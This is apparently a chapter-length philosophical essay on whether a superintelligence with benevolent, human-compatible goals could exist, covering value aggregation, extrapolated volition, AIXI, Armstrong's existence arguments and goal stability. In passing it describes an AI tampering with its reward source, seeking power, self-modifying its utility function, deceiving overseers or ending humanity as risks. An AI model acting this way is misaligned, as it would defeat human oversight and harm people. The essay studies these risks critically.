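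The better reply to the objection that human values are contradictory is that a goal can leave some questions open. When people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, Yudkowsky's proposed AI leaves the problem pending, calls a programmer or shuts down instead of guessing. Someone who can't decide whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City still clearly doesn't want both cities destroyed. Unlike the goal of having a number of apples that is both even and odd, a person's values are contradictory only in places. These contradictions narrow the goal of serving those values but leave plenty for an AI to do.

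### Combining the values of many people

A group can have inconsistent preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent, a result known as Condorcet's paradox. Suppose three people rank three possible futures from best to worst. Ann ranks them A, B, C, Bob ranks them B, C, A, and Cara ranks them C, A, B. Ann and Cara prefer A to B, Ann and Bob prefer B to C, and Bob and Cara prefer C to A. An AI that followed the majority would have no best future to aim for, because whichever one it chose, two of the three people would prefer another.

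The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes four conditions on a procedure for combining individual rankings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a further requirement, social ordering:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the procedure can handle any coherent set of individual rankings.
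- **Social ordering:** the result is always an ordering of the options, never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one person whose strict preferences the group always follows.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the group ranks two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Except in the simplest cases, no procedure meets all five. A standard proof starts with a group that gets its way whenever its members agree, and shows that the group can always be made smaller, until one person is left. By weak Pareto, the whole population is such a group. If Ann and Bob are also such a group, and everyone has the rankings given above, then the collective ranking puts B above C, because Ann and Bob both prefer B to C. If it also puts A at least level with B, then A is above C, although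 only Ann prefers A to C. If it instead puts B above A, then Bob gets his way, since only he prefers B to A. So either Ann or Bob gets their way against everyone else on some pair of options. Independence makes this hold whatever people think of the remaining option, and a further step extends it to every pair, which makes that person a dictator.

A designer can escape the theorem by giving up one of its conditions, such as unrestricted domain. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting works if the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, observes that no arrangement of the three options makes the rankings in Condorcet's paradox fit this pattern. Black's result is of limited use here because opinions about the whole future of humanity are unlikely to lie along one line.

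Giving up independence is more promising. Suppose each person gives two points to their favourite future, one to the next and none to the last. A, B and C then get three points each, a tie instead of a cycle, so the AI may choose any of them. However, adding or removing a third option can change how the group ranks the other two. One could also count how strongly people feel, which rankings do not show. In Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong and settled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60%.

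For premise 2, the easiest condition to drop is that the result must rank every option. An AI could count one future as better than another only if everyone preferred it. This rule would not rank A, B and C against each other, but it would rank all three above extinction if Ann, Bob and Cara all preferred them to extinction. Strict unanimity would let any one person block a ranking, so a usable rule would probably have to require only near-unanimity. Either rule would still give the AI definite outcomes to aim for and to avoid.

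*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) doubts that it is useful to think of humanity as having a single hidden goal that AI must help it discover. Gabriel thinks the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, not to identify the true morality. Both could be right without undermining premise 2, which requires a goal that would be good for people, not one that everyone secretly shares.

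### Ants that align humans

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligence would have options people could never have dreamed of, and that human concepts would fit those options badly. Since nobody can give an example of an option humans can't think of, he imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, and writes the memoirs of seven such humans. He assumes the alignment works and asks whether the ants would be satisfied with the result.

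In one memoir, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters for the ants, but when disease strikes they don't know what to do, because they have studied only their tasks. In another, humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters breed them on vast farms and release them next to ant colonies. Restrictions prevent this but bring other problems. Humans who may only give information can't explain a fungus to an ant. Humans who may only take actions that ants would recognise can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. If the ant hill is sacred and everything else is open to change, humans fill other planets with laboratories to protect unaltered ant hills on Earth, and no ant ever leaves Earth. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood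 what humans understand. It decides to send some ants into space at close to the speed of light, though its members disagree about this.

Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, since an ant that could understand physics would have to be very different from an ant. This is a serious objection to a superintelligence whose goal is to give people what they want, but a weaker one if its goal is to promote their good. Conitzer stipulates that alignment means doing what the ants would want by their own concepts, not taking care of them as humans see fit. He says that if the Council simply maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would mostly be acting on its own conclusions about what is good for them. That could still be benevolent, even though it would not be alignment in his sense.

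The memoirs also differ in how badly things go for the ants. The humans cause the disaster of the anteater farms. In the restricted cases, they fail to prevent a disaster that would have happened without them, and the ants with the sacred hill are safer than ants have ever been. Conitzer accepts that we might settle for some of these outcomes, as long as we admit what we would be giving up. A modest human-compatible goal requires no more than this, so his argument counts mostly against goals that are supposed to make the best of every opportunity.

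Our wishes can also apply to things we don't understand. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would still not want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system with paperclips. Conitzer suspects that humans will never be able to understand some important matters, and suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit. Even so, a person could sensibly ask a superintelligence not to use things beyond our understanding to kill people.

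### A benevolent machine that wants no more people

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that is altruistic, respects human interests and reasons about morality better than any human. It reasons as follows:

1. Conscious creatures on Earth suffer much more than they realise, and almost none of them achieves even a neutral balance of good and bad experience.
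2. Suffering is more than the opposite of happiness, because it brings an urgent need for change. This is why people think it matters more to help someone who is suffering than to make a happy person happier.
3. Human values therefore imply that minimising suffering is more important than maximising happiness.
4. Nobody can suffer from their own non-existence.
5. So non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.
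6. People cannot see this, because evolution has given them an "existence bias", which makes them try to stay alive in almost any circumstances.

The machine then decides to act benevolently. Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad, and Metzinger explains that its supporters generally want people to stop having children, not to kill anyone. He claims that the scenario contains no contradiction, not that it will happen. The scenario does not assume that there are moral facts, since the machine is looking for the most consistent interpretation of values that people already have.

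Several steps are doubtful. Metzinger admits that the first might be false, or that people could make it false with meditation, drugs or neurotechnology, perhaps with the machine's help. The third does not follow from the second, because one can think reducing suffering is more urgent than adding happiness and still think a life containing both is worth living. Metzinger asks whether the machine would give suffering absolute or only relative priority. If the priority is relative, the conclusion depends on how much good people's lives contain.

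In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Lukas Gloor adds that the argument considers only experiences and leaves out people's life goals. His main objection is that the scenario doesn't specify how the machine learned ethics. If it inferred people's values from their choices, it would never conclude that they were biased towards existing. It could reach that conclusion only if its makers had told it to look behind people's choices and had decided how it should do so. Gloor thinks the real question is whether we would give a superintelligence instructions that allowed this outcome, or rule it out in advance.

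These objections make Metzinger's conclusion less plausible, but a machine could still accept it. A machine can be benevolent because of what it wants and still have a goal that is not human-compatible, because compatibility depends on what happens when the goal is achieved. If the machine were wrong about the facts, or gave suffering too much weight, it would be benevolent but bad for people. If it were right, the end of humanity would be good for people in some sense, and Müller and Cannon suggest that if extinction were the most ethical course, we should probably not call it a risk. But people would hardly be safe and free, and Metzinger expects them to declare war on the machine. A rule against overriding people's decisions would prevent this outcome, but it would also prevent the machine from overruling people who were making a terrible mistake.

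### Pointing at values instead of listing them

Designers might define an AI's goal indirectly, in terms of human minds, instead of stating what is good for people. Yudkowsky proposed this because he thought any short list of moral principles would leave too much out. Humans have hundreds of drives, and an AI that had only ten of them might protect people from harm but take away their liberty.

Yudkowsky's alternative is "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would predict what each person would want under those conditions, including how they would influence one another, and act where the predicted wishes strongly agreed. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about one particular future. People's extrapolated wishes could also replace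 the whole arrangement, which he meant only as a starting point. He argues that someone who believes in a particular morality would lose nothing if its reasoning would convince any open-minded person, because the extrapolation would discover it.

Pointing at values saves designers from having to list them, but they still have to decide where to point. Yudkowsky writes that the "decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". Someone must choose how far to extrapolate people's values, and whether to extrapolate those of infants and people with Alzheimer's disease in the same way as everyone else's. He concedes that different acceptable starting definitions might lead to different stable results. Gloor similarly notes that there are many ways to resolve a single person's inconsistencies. Gabriel finds the same problem in proposals for AI to learn values from examples, because someone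 has to choose the examples and decide whether to include the behaviour of sociopaths.

Checking the result in advance would not entirely solve this. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would approve or reject the predicted outcome. But a judge from 1800 might well have rejected the America of 2000.

*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations instead of human flaws, objects that Yudkowsky's proposal requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation. It recommends a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, part of which people can check today, and defends it on the grounds that these qualities help almost any set of goals succeed. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humans would approve of some benevolent deception, while the minimum standard would forbid this. The standard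 may be a good limit on an AI's conduct, but it does not give the AI a benevolent goal. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does aim at human flourishing, but it does not assume that flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and it expects many different actors to pursue many different goals.

Designers could choose among many methods of extrapolation, but this matters little for premise 2, because each complete method gives a definite goal and only one of those goals has to be good for people. Tractability is a bigger worry. Yudkowsky thinks exact prediction of human social interaction is probably impossible, so his AI would act only on what it could predict. If it could predict very little, or if people's extrapolated wishes rarely agreed, the AI would do almost nothing, which would be safe but would not do people much good.

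### Which targets the orthogonality thesis covers

The orthogonality thesis clearly covers obedience, since an AI can have following instructions as its final goal, and people know how to follow instructions for pay. But obedience is human-compatible only if the people giving the orders want something good. The thesis also covers giving one person what they want in ordinary cases, bringing about what nearly everyone wants, and preventing what nearly everyone fears. Beyond these cases, "what people want" isn't a definite goal until someone chooses how to combine and extrapolate their wishes.

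Doing what is right is the least clear goal. If there are moral facts, the goal may be definite, but nobody can yet say exactly what it is. If there are none, an AI could only follow some set of moral beliefs. Gabriel points out that in practice it would have to do that even if there are moral facts.

The full human good is not much clearer, but an incomplete version of it is definite enough. An AI could want, for its own sake, that people have enough health, security and freedom to run their own lives. Gabriel discusses "satisficing", or requiring only enough of certain goods, as a possible way to reduce the dangers of strong optimisation. The word "enough" matters because an AI that maximised health and security might sacrifice whatever its makers had left off the list. The goal also has to include freedom, or the AI might protect people by controlling them. People could work towards this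 goal if paid to, and having it does not require ranking every possible future. A superintelligence with this goal would want a large part of people's good for its own sake, and premise 2 needs only one such goal.

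## Arguments that such a system could exist

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis argue that a superintelligence could have the goal of people's welfare, which here means giving people enough health, security and freedom. They use existence arguments, which aim to show that an agent with great intelligence and a given goal could exist.

"Could exist" has at least three senses. A system is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is physically possible if the laws of nature and the resources of the universe allow it. It is buildable if people could get from what they know now to a working example. Most arguments that such a system could exist don't show that it is buildable, and some show only that it is logically possible.

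### AIXI, an ideal agent with a slot for the goal

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent called AIXI. At each step, AIXI acts, and its environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) credits this openness to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence. AIXI also follows Ockham's advice to prefer simple hypotheses, so the weight it first gives an environment falls exponentially with the length of the shortest program that describes it. As evidence comes in, AIXI lowers the weight of environments that predict it badly.

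A policy, π, is a rule that picks an action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. Write h for a history up to time t, r for the reward at each time, and γ for a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The weighted mixture of all the candidate environments is ξ, so ξ^π(h) is the probability that AIXI gives to history h if it follows policy π. The value of the policy is

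$$V^{\pi}_{\xi} = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \sum_{h_{1:t}} \gamma_t \, r_t \, \xi^{\pi}(h_{1:t})$$

and AIXI follows the policy with the highest value.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) works through a small example with a single known environment. At each step the agent can choose action 1 for a reward of 1, or action 2 for a reward of 2, but action 2 has an even chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The discount is 1/2 at the first step and halves at each later one. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, and always choosing action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...) = 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. If the reward for action 2 were 4, always choosing it would be worth 4/3, and the agent would take the risk even though the danger and its method of choosing were the same.

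The existence argument relies on AIXI's ability to work with any reward signal. Armstrong points out that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, and that AIXI is the best possible maximiser of such signals. Weak approximations of AIXI show the same flexibility in practice. Hutter reports that one agent learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

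AIXI is only logically possible, because no computer could run it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, which is the reward an agent would expect to collect across all computable environments and tasks, with simpler ones counting for more. No computer could calculate this measure exactly either. Computable variants of AIXI exist in theory, but Armstrong notes that they would need enormous amounts of computing power.

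The measure also assumes part of what the argument is meant to show. It defines intelligence as success at whatever task an agent is given, so the agent's goal cannot affect how intelligent it is. Müller and Cannon, who think general intelligence includes reflecting on one's goals, could accept every theorem about AIXI and still deny that it is generally intelligent. This objection matters little if intelligence is only the skill Bostrom has in mind, since AIXI has as much of that skill as any agent could.

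### Why a reward signal is not people's welfare

The more serious problem is that AIXI maximizes its reward, which is not the same thing as people's welfare. Suppose officials survey people's health, security and freedom every day and send AIXI a higher number when the results improve. In one future, people thrive and the numbers are high. In another, AIXI has taken control of the office that sends the numbers, people are miserable, and the numbers are just as high. AIXI's observations could be identical in the two futures, and it would then have no preference between them. Wyeth and Hutter think AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever the form of its reward.

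Armstrong revised his paper because of this problem. In his 2012 draft, he wrote that AIXI-like methods work for any utility function, meaning any numerical ranking of outcomes. A commenter replied that AIXI can maximise only a sensory reward channel. Its candidate environments describe the world in every way a program could, so a designer cannot point to a fixed part of them that represents people. Armstrong thanked the commenter, and the published version refers to measurable goals and reward signals. In a footnote, he sets aside the problem of measuring a goal. That omission does not matter for chess, where the board shows who has won, but measuring people's welfare is most of what a designer would need to solve.

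Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility function over the agent's whole history, and prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous one. Continuity means roughly that two histories which agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. This allows goals that no external reward expresses, such as that of an agent motivated by surprise, which explores for the sake of knowledge. The continuity condition excludes some goals about the endless future, such as people being free at all times after some date.

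The wider choice of utility functions would help a benevolent agent in one way. AIXI collects no more reward after its interaction with the world ends, so it has no reason to care what happens to people afterwards. In Wyeth and Hutter's version, a designer can assign a utility to a history that stops, and so could make it worthwhile for the agent to let people switch it off. But the utility still depends only on what the agent did and observed. An agent would need a goal about the world outside its history to prefer real welfare to convincing evidence of it.

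Armstrong's other ideal agent provides a better case for logical possibility than AIXI does. He imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that understands physics and computes the future, and an obedient agent inside the universe that takes its advice. The supercomputer calculates what happens to everything, so a faked survey would not fool it. Someone would still have to specify which of the computed arrangements of matter contain people who are doing well. That looks hard, but it involves no evident contradiction.

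### A perfect designer and seven claims

Armstrong then moves from ideal agents to ones that could exist in our universe:

1. Imagine a super-agent with goal G and impossibly large resources.
2. Give it the task of designing and training an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish G.
3. The super-agent would design the most effective AI possible for the purpose.
4. That AI could therefore exist, even though its designer could not.

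To bring out what a critic would have to believe, Armstrong lists seven claims. Anyone who says that superintelligence and some goal G cannot go together is committed to all of them. If G is people's welfare, they are as follows:

1. No efficient algorithm with the goal of people's welfare can exist in the real world.
2. A being with that goal and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail if it tried to design one.
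3. A human society would fail too, even if it were highly motivated and had a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
4. A rich human society that was highly motivated to achieve people's welfare could not achieve it.
5. The same is true of any alien society.
6. No course of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, could produce a highly efficient intelligence that pursued people's welfare.
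7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one either.

Armstrong presents claims 2 to 7 as consequences of claim 1, so they are not separate implausibilities, and a critic who believes claim 1 may accept them. Evidence against any of them is also evidence against claim 1. In claim 3, Armstrong rules out the possibility that the society fails because it doesn't really try. A powerful and truthful being could threaten to destroy everyone unless they succeeded, and could promise that nobody would ever use the result.

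The fourth and strangest claim is that a society, treated as a kind of algorithm, cannot achieve the goal. Even when the goal is paperclips, Armstrong thinks this seems to contradict everything we know about human nature, because people can organise themselves to do almost anything if they have a strong enough motive. When the goal is their own welfare, they already have the motive. Societies that feed their children, treat their sick and protect their citizens' liberty have achieved part of the goal, and a richer and more determined society could presumably achieve more.

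A critic can avoid being refuted by examples of successful societies by stating claim 1 more carefully. No human society is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, so the critic could say that societies, and machines as capable as a society, can pursue people's welfare but no superintelligence can. Claim 4 would then not follow from claim 1, and the examples would not refute claim 1. The critic would still have to explain why systems more capable than a society could not pursue people's welfare, and claims 2, 3, 6 and 7 would still follow.

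The weakest step in the super-agent argument is the assumption that the super-agent's best design would be good enough. The super-agent would certainly find the best AI for promoting people's welfare that our world allows. But if no physically possible agent with that goal could be very intelligent, the best design would be mediocre. Armstrong says only that the AI can exist "if the super-agent can succeed". The draft places the burden of proof on the critic, which seems fair when nobody has given a reason why the design should fail. The argument gives us good grounds for believing that such an AI is physically possible, but it doesn't prove it.

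The super-agent could also succeed at its task without building a benevolent AI. It was asked to build an AI that would bring about people's welfare, and the most effective machine might have a different final goal, such as following an extremely detailed rulebook that results in people's welfare. That goal would be human-compatible, but the machine would not care about people. One can restrict the task to AIs that want people's welfare for its own sake, though that might be harder.

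### Copying a kind person

Humans show that kindness is possible at one fairly high level of intelligence, since some people want others to do well even if they gain nothing from it. Armstrong argues that if people can build AI at all, they could build a human-level AI with any goal that a human has ever had. In the simplest case, the AI would be a whole brain emulation, a digital copy of a particular person's brain. If that person were kind and the copy were faithful, the AI would be kind too.

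The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce whatever makes the person kind. Armstrong argues that it can, because every known law of nature works like an algorithm, sometimes with an element of chance, and nobody has found processes in the brain that break those laws. Someone who thinks the mind depends on something no program can copy will reject this. For AIs that are not copies, Armstrong says only that human goals are the ones we understand best and so the easiest to try to implement. His survey of human motives includes religious saints, firefighters, serial killers and crowds who enjoyed public executions, so the same reasoning implies that a cruel AI is also possible.

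If the argument works, it shows that a kind human-level AI is physically possible, and that people could build one if they can build human-level AI at all. It doesn't show the same for superintelligence, because kindness might not survive a great increase in intelligence and power.

One way to make a copied person more capable without altering their mind is to run the copy faster. A copy running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through a century in about five weeks. It would start with exactly the kind person's values, but few of us would expect our characters to stay the same after a century with only much slower people to talk to. Power might also change the copy. People need help from others, and others can stop them, and some of what passes for kindness may depend on this. A copy that needed nobody, and that nobody could stop, might lose that part of its kindness.

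Armstrong offers some evidence that intelligence itself isn't an obstacle to benevolence. Among famous scientists, he describes Darwin as very humanitarian, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun as amoral, and Newton as vindictive, which hints that high intelligence has little effect on ethics. The comparison covers only the narrow range from ordinary people to geniuses. Armstrong also notes that few scientists have been in a position to show genuinely evil behaviour, so the examples provide almost no evidence about how power affects ethics.

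A commenter on Armstrong's draft suggests how a great increase in intelligence might change a person's goals. Beyond a certain level, an agent may need philosophical ability, meaning the ability to solve confusing problems that are hard to formalise, to keep improving itself. The same ability might lead the agent to question its goals and drop those that seem arbitrary. Another commenter replies that an agent which knows its goal has no reason to drop it merely for being arbitrary, since dropping it would not help to achieve it. A reply to this was that people don't have goals in such a strict sense, only tendencies to behave in certain ways and values that they state vaguely. If that is correct, a copied person is a poor starting point for a benevolent superintelligence, because an agent with a precise goal would have a reason to protect it, while a kind person might reason their way into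 giving up kindness or adopting a stranger version of it.

A system could also become more capable without any single mind becoming smarter. Armstrong argues in a footnote that even if intelligence above some level forced every agent towards the same goals, a large society of closely linked AIs below that level could work as one "superorganism" with any goal its builders chose. A million copies of kind and capable people, who never tired and shared everything they learned, might outperform any existing institution while each stayed as kind as before. But organisations of decent people sometimes do harm that no member wants, and a million good mathematicians may never have the idea that one much better mathematician would have. Even so, this seems the most promising route from kind people to something far more capable.

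Armstrong's other ways of extending human goals are less useful for benevolence. One is to combine a threatened agent and its threatener in a single program, where one part measures progress towards the goal and punishes or erases the other if progress stops. This would work for any measurable goal, but a system that served people's welfare under threat would value that welfare only as a means of survival. Armstrong expects that a human-like agent would soon adopt the goal as its own, as hostages do in Stockholm syndrome. He may be right, but coercion would be an odd basis for benevolence.

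### Kind builders

Armstrong thinks the orthogonality thesis is most vulnerable when applied to superintelligences that people could build, because, as Wei Dai suspected, the available methods might never produce systems with certain goals. He mainly argues against convergence, the idea that any superintelligence people build would end up with one of a small set of goals. If that were true, capable builders who wanted a different goal would always fail to give it to the system, even if they anticipated the problem and did everything they could to prevent it.

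Applied to people's welfare, this means that kind builders who could build a superintelligence would be unable to make it kind. It seems unlikely that such an obstacle would exist for kind builders in particular. Armstrong adds that builders who fail to give a system the goal they intended won't necessarily converge on the same goal, because accidents and faulty implementation might produce any of a wide range of goals.

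This is a good reply to convergence, but it gives benevolence much less support. Armstrong concedes that his argument is weaker against incompleteness, since it is more plausible that some types of goals are out of reach than that nearly all are. People's welfare could be one of the unreachable goals. Convergence would also be false if builders produced a thousand superintelligences with different goals, none of them benevolent. The argument removes one reason for thinking that well-meaning builders must fail, but it does not show that any available method would let them succeed.

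### Borrowing the predictions of an oracle

Armstrong's next argument does not require raising an agent's intelligence. He defines an oracle as a superintelligent AI that accurately answers people's questions about the world, including what would happen if they adopted a certain policy. If an oracle were attached to a human-level AI whose goal is people's welfare, the human-level AI could think of possible actions, ask the oracle what each would lead to, and pick the one with the best result. The combined system would be a superintelligence with that goal. So anyone who thinks such a superintelligence is impossible must also think that oracles are impossible or that a human-level AI could not have this goal.

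Like Yudkowsky's objection to convergence, the argument separates prediction from choice. According to Armstrong, a critic must hold that a machine can predict well with certain goals but would lose this skill if those goals changed.

An agent with modest abilities could gain a lot by consulting an oracle. For example, a chess beginner who knows only the rules could become nearly unbeatable by asking of each possible move, "If I play this and keep consulting you, will I win?" With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, this would take about 1,800 questions.

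A chess player chooses from a short list of legal moves, but there is no such list of actions in the world. A human-level agent that wanted to improve people's lives could ask only about plans it had thought of, and the best plans might be ones that no human would think of. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the combined system might predict like a superintelligence but plan like a person. The agent could instead ask the oracle to propose the best plan for people's welfare, but it would then have to define welfare clearly enough for the oracle to search for such a plan. It would also have to judge the answers, and it would face the same problem as Conitzer's ants when two predicted futures differed in ways it lacked the concepts to understand.

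An oracle may also be hard to build. It has to answer accurately and have no goals that would lead it to mislead, because a superintelligence that answers questions to get something else could steer its questioner. Armstrong makes a related argument about having a large committee of human-level AIs check a superintelligence's actions. He says that anyone who denies this could work must think the superintelligence could always trick the committee. He admits that the argument fails if AI becomes "fantastically superhuman", which is when people would most want a guarantee. The oracle argument therefore makes a benevolent superintelligence about as possible as an honest oracle, and people who could build one would probably be close to building the other.

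### A proof without a design

Some defenders of alignment have tried to prove that an aligned superintelligence exists without describing one. A proof like this is called nonconstructive. Mathematicians often accept such proofs, for example when they show that an equation must have a solution somewhere between two numbers without finding it. The argument for aligned superintelligence goes roughly as follows:

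1. Consider every outcome that a group of up to ten billion people could in principle bring about with their hands and voices.
2. Each of these outcomes has a finite description, of limited length, so there are finitely many of them, and at least one is as good as any other.
3. To reach that outcome, people would have to respond in certain ways to what they observed. A table could list the right response to every possible observation.
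4. A computer program can consist of such a table.
5. So there is a program that achieves the best outcome people could reach, and this program is an aligned superintelligence.

The second step holds if there are finitely many outcomes and the ranking has no cycles. It fails for a majority vote over rankings like Ann's, Bob's and Cara's. A critic may therefore object that human preferences are too incoherent for a best outcome to exist. The defender can answer that the AI can't be blamed for failing to achieve something nobody has specified. Or the defender can settle for an outcome to which nobody clearly prefers another.

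The table exists mathematically, as very large numbers do. A table covering only 300 yes-or-no observations would need 2^300 rows, about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So the proof shows only that the system is logically possible, unless a smaller program could give nearly the same responses. A defender can reasonably reply that the group of people in step 1 would produce the responses with ordinary brains, so the responses cannot require an impossibly large device. Even then, a physical machine takes time to answer, gives off heat and affects the world merely by running, and the proof does not account for those effects. They are probably small compared with what ten billion people do to the world, but the proof does not show this.

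Another objection defeats the proof as it stands. The program counts as a superintelligence only because the defender says that anything that achieves the best outcome must be one. By the same reasoning, one could prove that absolute monarchy can be ideal by taking the best government people could have and calling it an absolute monarchy because nothing could govern better. People who doubt that a superintelligence can be good for humans suspect that the best outcomes do not involve machines vastly more capable than humans. A proof has to start from what makes something a superintelligence, such as outperforming people in nearly every domain, and show that this is compatible with a good outcome. The table's outcome is by definition one that people could have reached by themselves, so it may contain nothing superhuman.

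A related argument relies on computer copies of people. Suppose computers could copy every person so well that no test could tell the copy's output from the original's, and that copies then replaced the people who run the world, one at a time. If any replacement changed how the world went, that change would be a test that told the copy from the person, which contradicts the assumption. So a world run by the copies would go just as it would have gone under people. But this result is only as good as human government, which many people would not call benevolent. Getting a superintelligence from it would require speeding up the copies or multiplying them, which raises the same doubts as with the kind person.

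Critics also object that the proof is about reaching a single outcome, while people want certain things, such as their safety, to last indefinitely. Perhaps safety is incompatible with the presence of any superintelligence, for instance because a very capable system would run physics experiments that turned out to be disastrous. The best short answer is that if a superintelligence is, by the critics' own definition, better than ten billion people at everything, it must also be better than they are at holding back. It could decline to run the experiments, to improve itself, or to do anything at all. An AI that did nothing would not make the world notably worse, so it would count as aligned on a weak definition that requires nothing more.

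It's hard to see what could make such an AI impossible. An AI can refrain from using an ability without losing it, just as a boxer can choose not to punch, which answers one participant's objection that an AI that disables itself stops being a superintelligence. The AI would have a human-compatible goal, since it would leave people as safe and free as they were without it. But it wouldn't help them, and it might care about them no more than the superintelligence that wanted only to study distant stars.

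It is also unclear whether the table wants anything, as a benevolent agent must. A complete enough table would pass Armstrong's informal test for having a goal, which looks only at the outcomes an agent reaches. But anyone who thinks having a goal takes more, such as representing it and choosing actions because of it, will say that the table only behaves as a benevolent agent would.

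## Whether a benevolent system could keep its goals and compete

A proof that a benevolent superintelligence could exist would not show that it could stay benevolent. A system able to rewrite its own program might also rewrite its goals. Even if it kept them, caring about people might slow it down so much that less caring rivals would determine the outcome. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis have a good answer to the worry about changing goals, but a much less complete one to the worry about rivals.

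### Gandhi and the pill

Arbital describes a thought experiment in which Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. If Gandhi knows what the pill does, he will refuse it, because he expects that taking it would lead him to murder people, and he thinks that would be bad. He judges the consequences of taking the pill by the values he has when he decides, as he would for any other act, so he needs no special rule against changing his goals. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse a pill that made it care about the welfare of sapient life. A goal is reflectively stable if an agent that has it, and could change it, would choose to keep it.

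Bostrom calls the general version "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. The argument covers only final goals. A benevolent system would drop an instrumental goal, such as producing a certain drug, once it learned that the drug didn't work. Bostrom thinks keeping final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival, since software can copy itself or move to another machine. Deleting a benevolent program would do little harm to its goals if an exact copy kept running.

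Bostrom allows four exceptions to the tendency of agents to preserve their final goals. An agent might change its goals to make a good impression on others, or because others have preferences about what its goals are. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Or it might drop part of a goal because storing or processing that part takes too many resources, given how rarely it would make a difference. The last exception is a worry for a benevolent system, because human well-being is a complicated goal with many parts that matter only in rare situations, while the goal of making paperclips has almost no parts to drop.

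Human values seem less stable than the Gandhi example suggests. Bostrom observes that we often seem happy to let our values drift, and sometimes change them knowingly. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children now. This is another reason to doubt that a digital copy of a kind person would stay kind.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the argument altogether. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, they deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Someone is instrumentally irrational if they have a goal and fail to take the means to it. An agent that has abandoned a goal does not fail in this way, because it no longer has that goal. Southan and colleagues accept that an agent which believes killing is wrong might have a reason not to become a killer. But that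 reason comes from the agent's moral beliefs, and an argument about agents with arbitrary goals can't assume that they have such beliefs.

They may be right about what rationality requires, but whether abandoning a goal is irrational hardly matters for predicting what a system would do. An agent that scores every act by how well the consequences serve its present goal will give taking the pill a low score. The objection matters more for agents that don't choose in this way.

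### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, work out which agents choose this way. At each step in their model, an agent acts on the world and picks its utility function for the next step. In their example, an agent that plays chess by typing its moves discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead. The command changes its utility function to one that gives the highest possible score whatever happens.

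A made-up example shows how three kinds of agent would respond. Suppose the agent wins 60% of its games, a win is worth 1, and each game counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Winning every game would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, so winning 60% of them is worth 6. After typing the command, the agent would have no reason to choose good moves and would win perhaps 10% of its games.

| Agent | How it scores future games | Keeps its goal | Types the command |
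|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will go on playing as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for how the command would change its play | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might type it by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse, and Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will make only harmless changes to itself. They call part of this result nearly tautological, since the realistic agent maximises its original utility by definition. The result is still useful because it identifies two conditions: an agent must foresee what a change to itself would do, and must judge the result by its current goal. Intelligence helps an agent foresee the effects of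 a change but does not guarantee that it will judge them by its current goal.

The proof covers changes to the agent's goal but not to the evidence the agent receives. A realistic chess-playing agent might still reprogram the board to report wins, just as AIXI might take over the office that sends its rewards.

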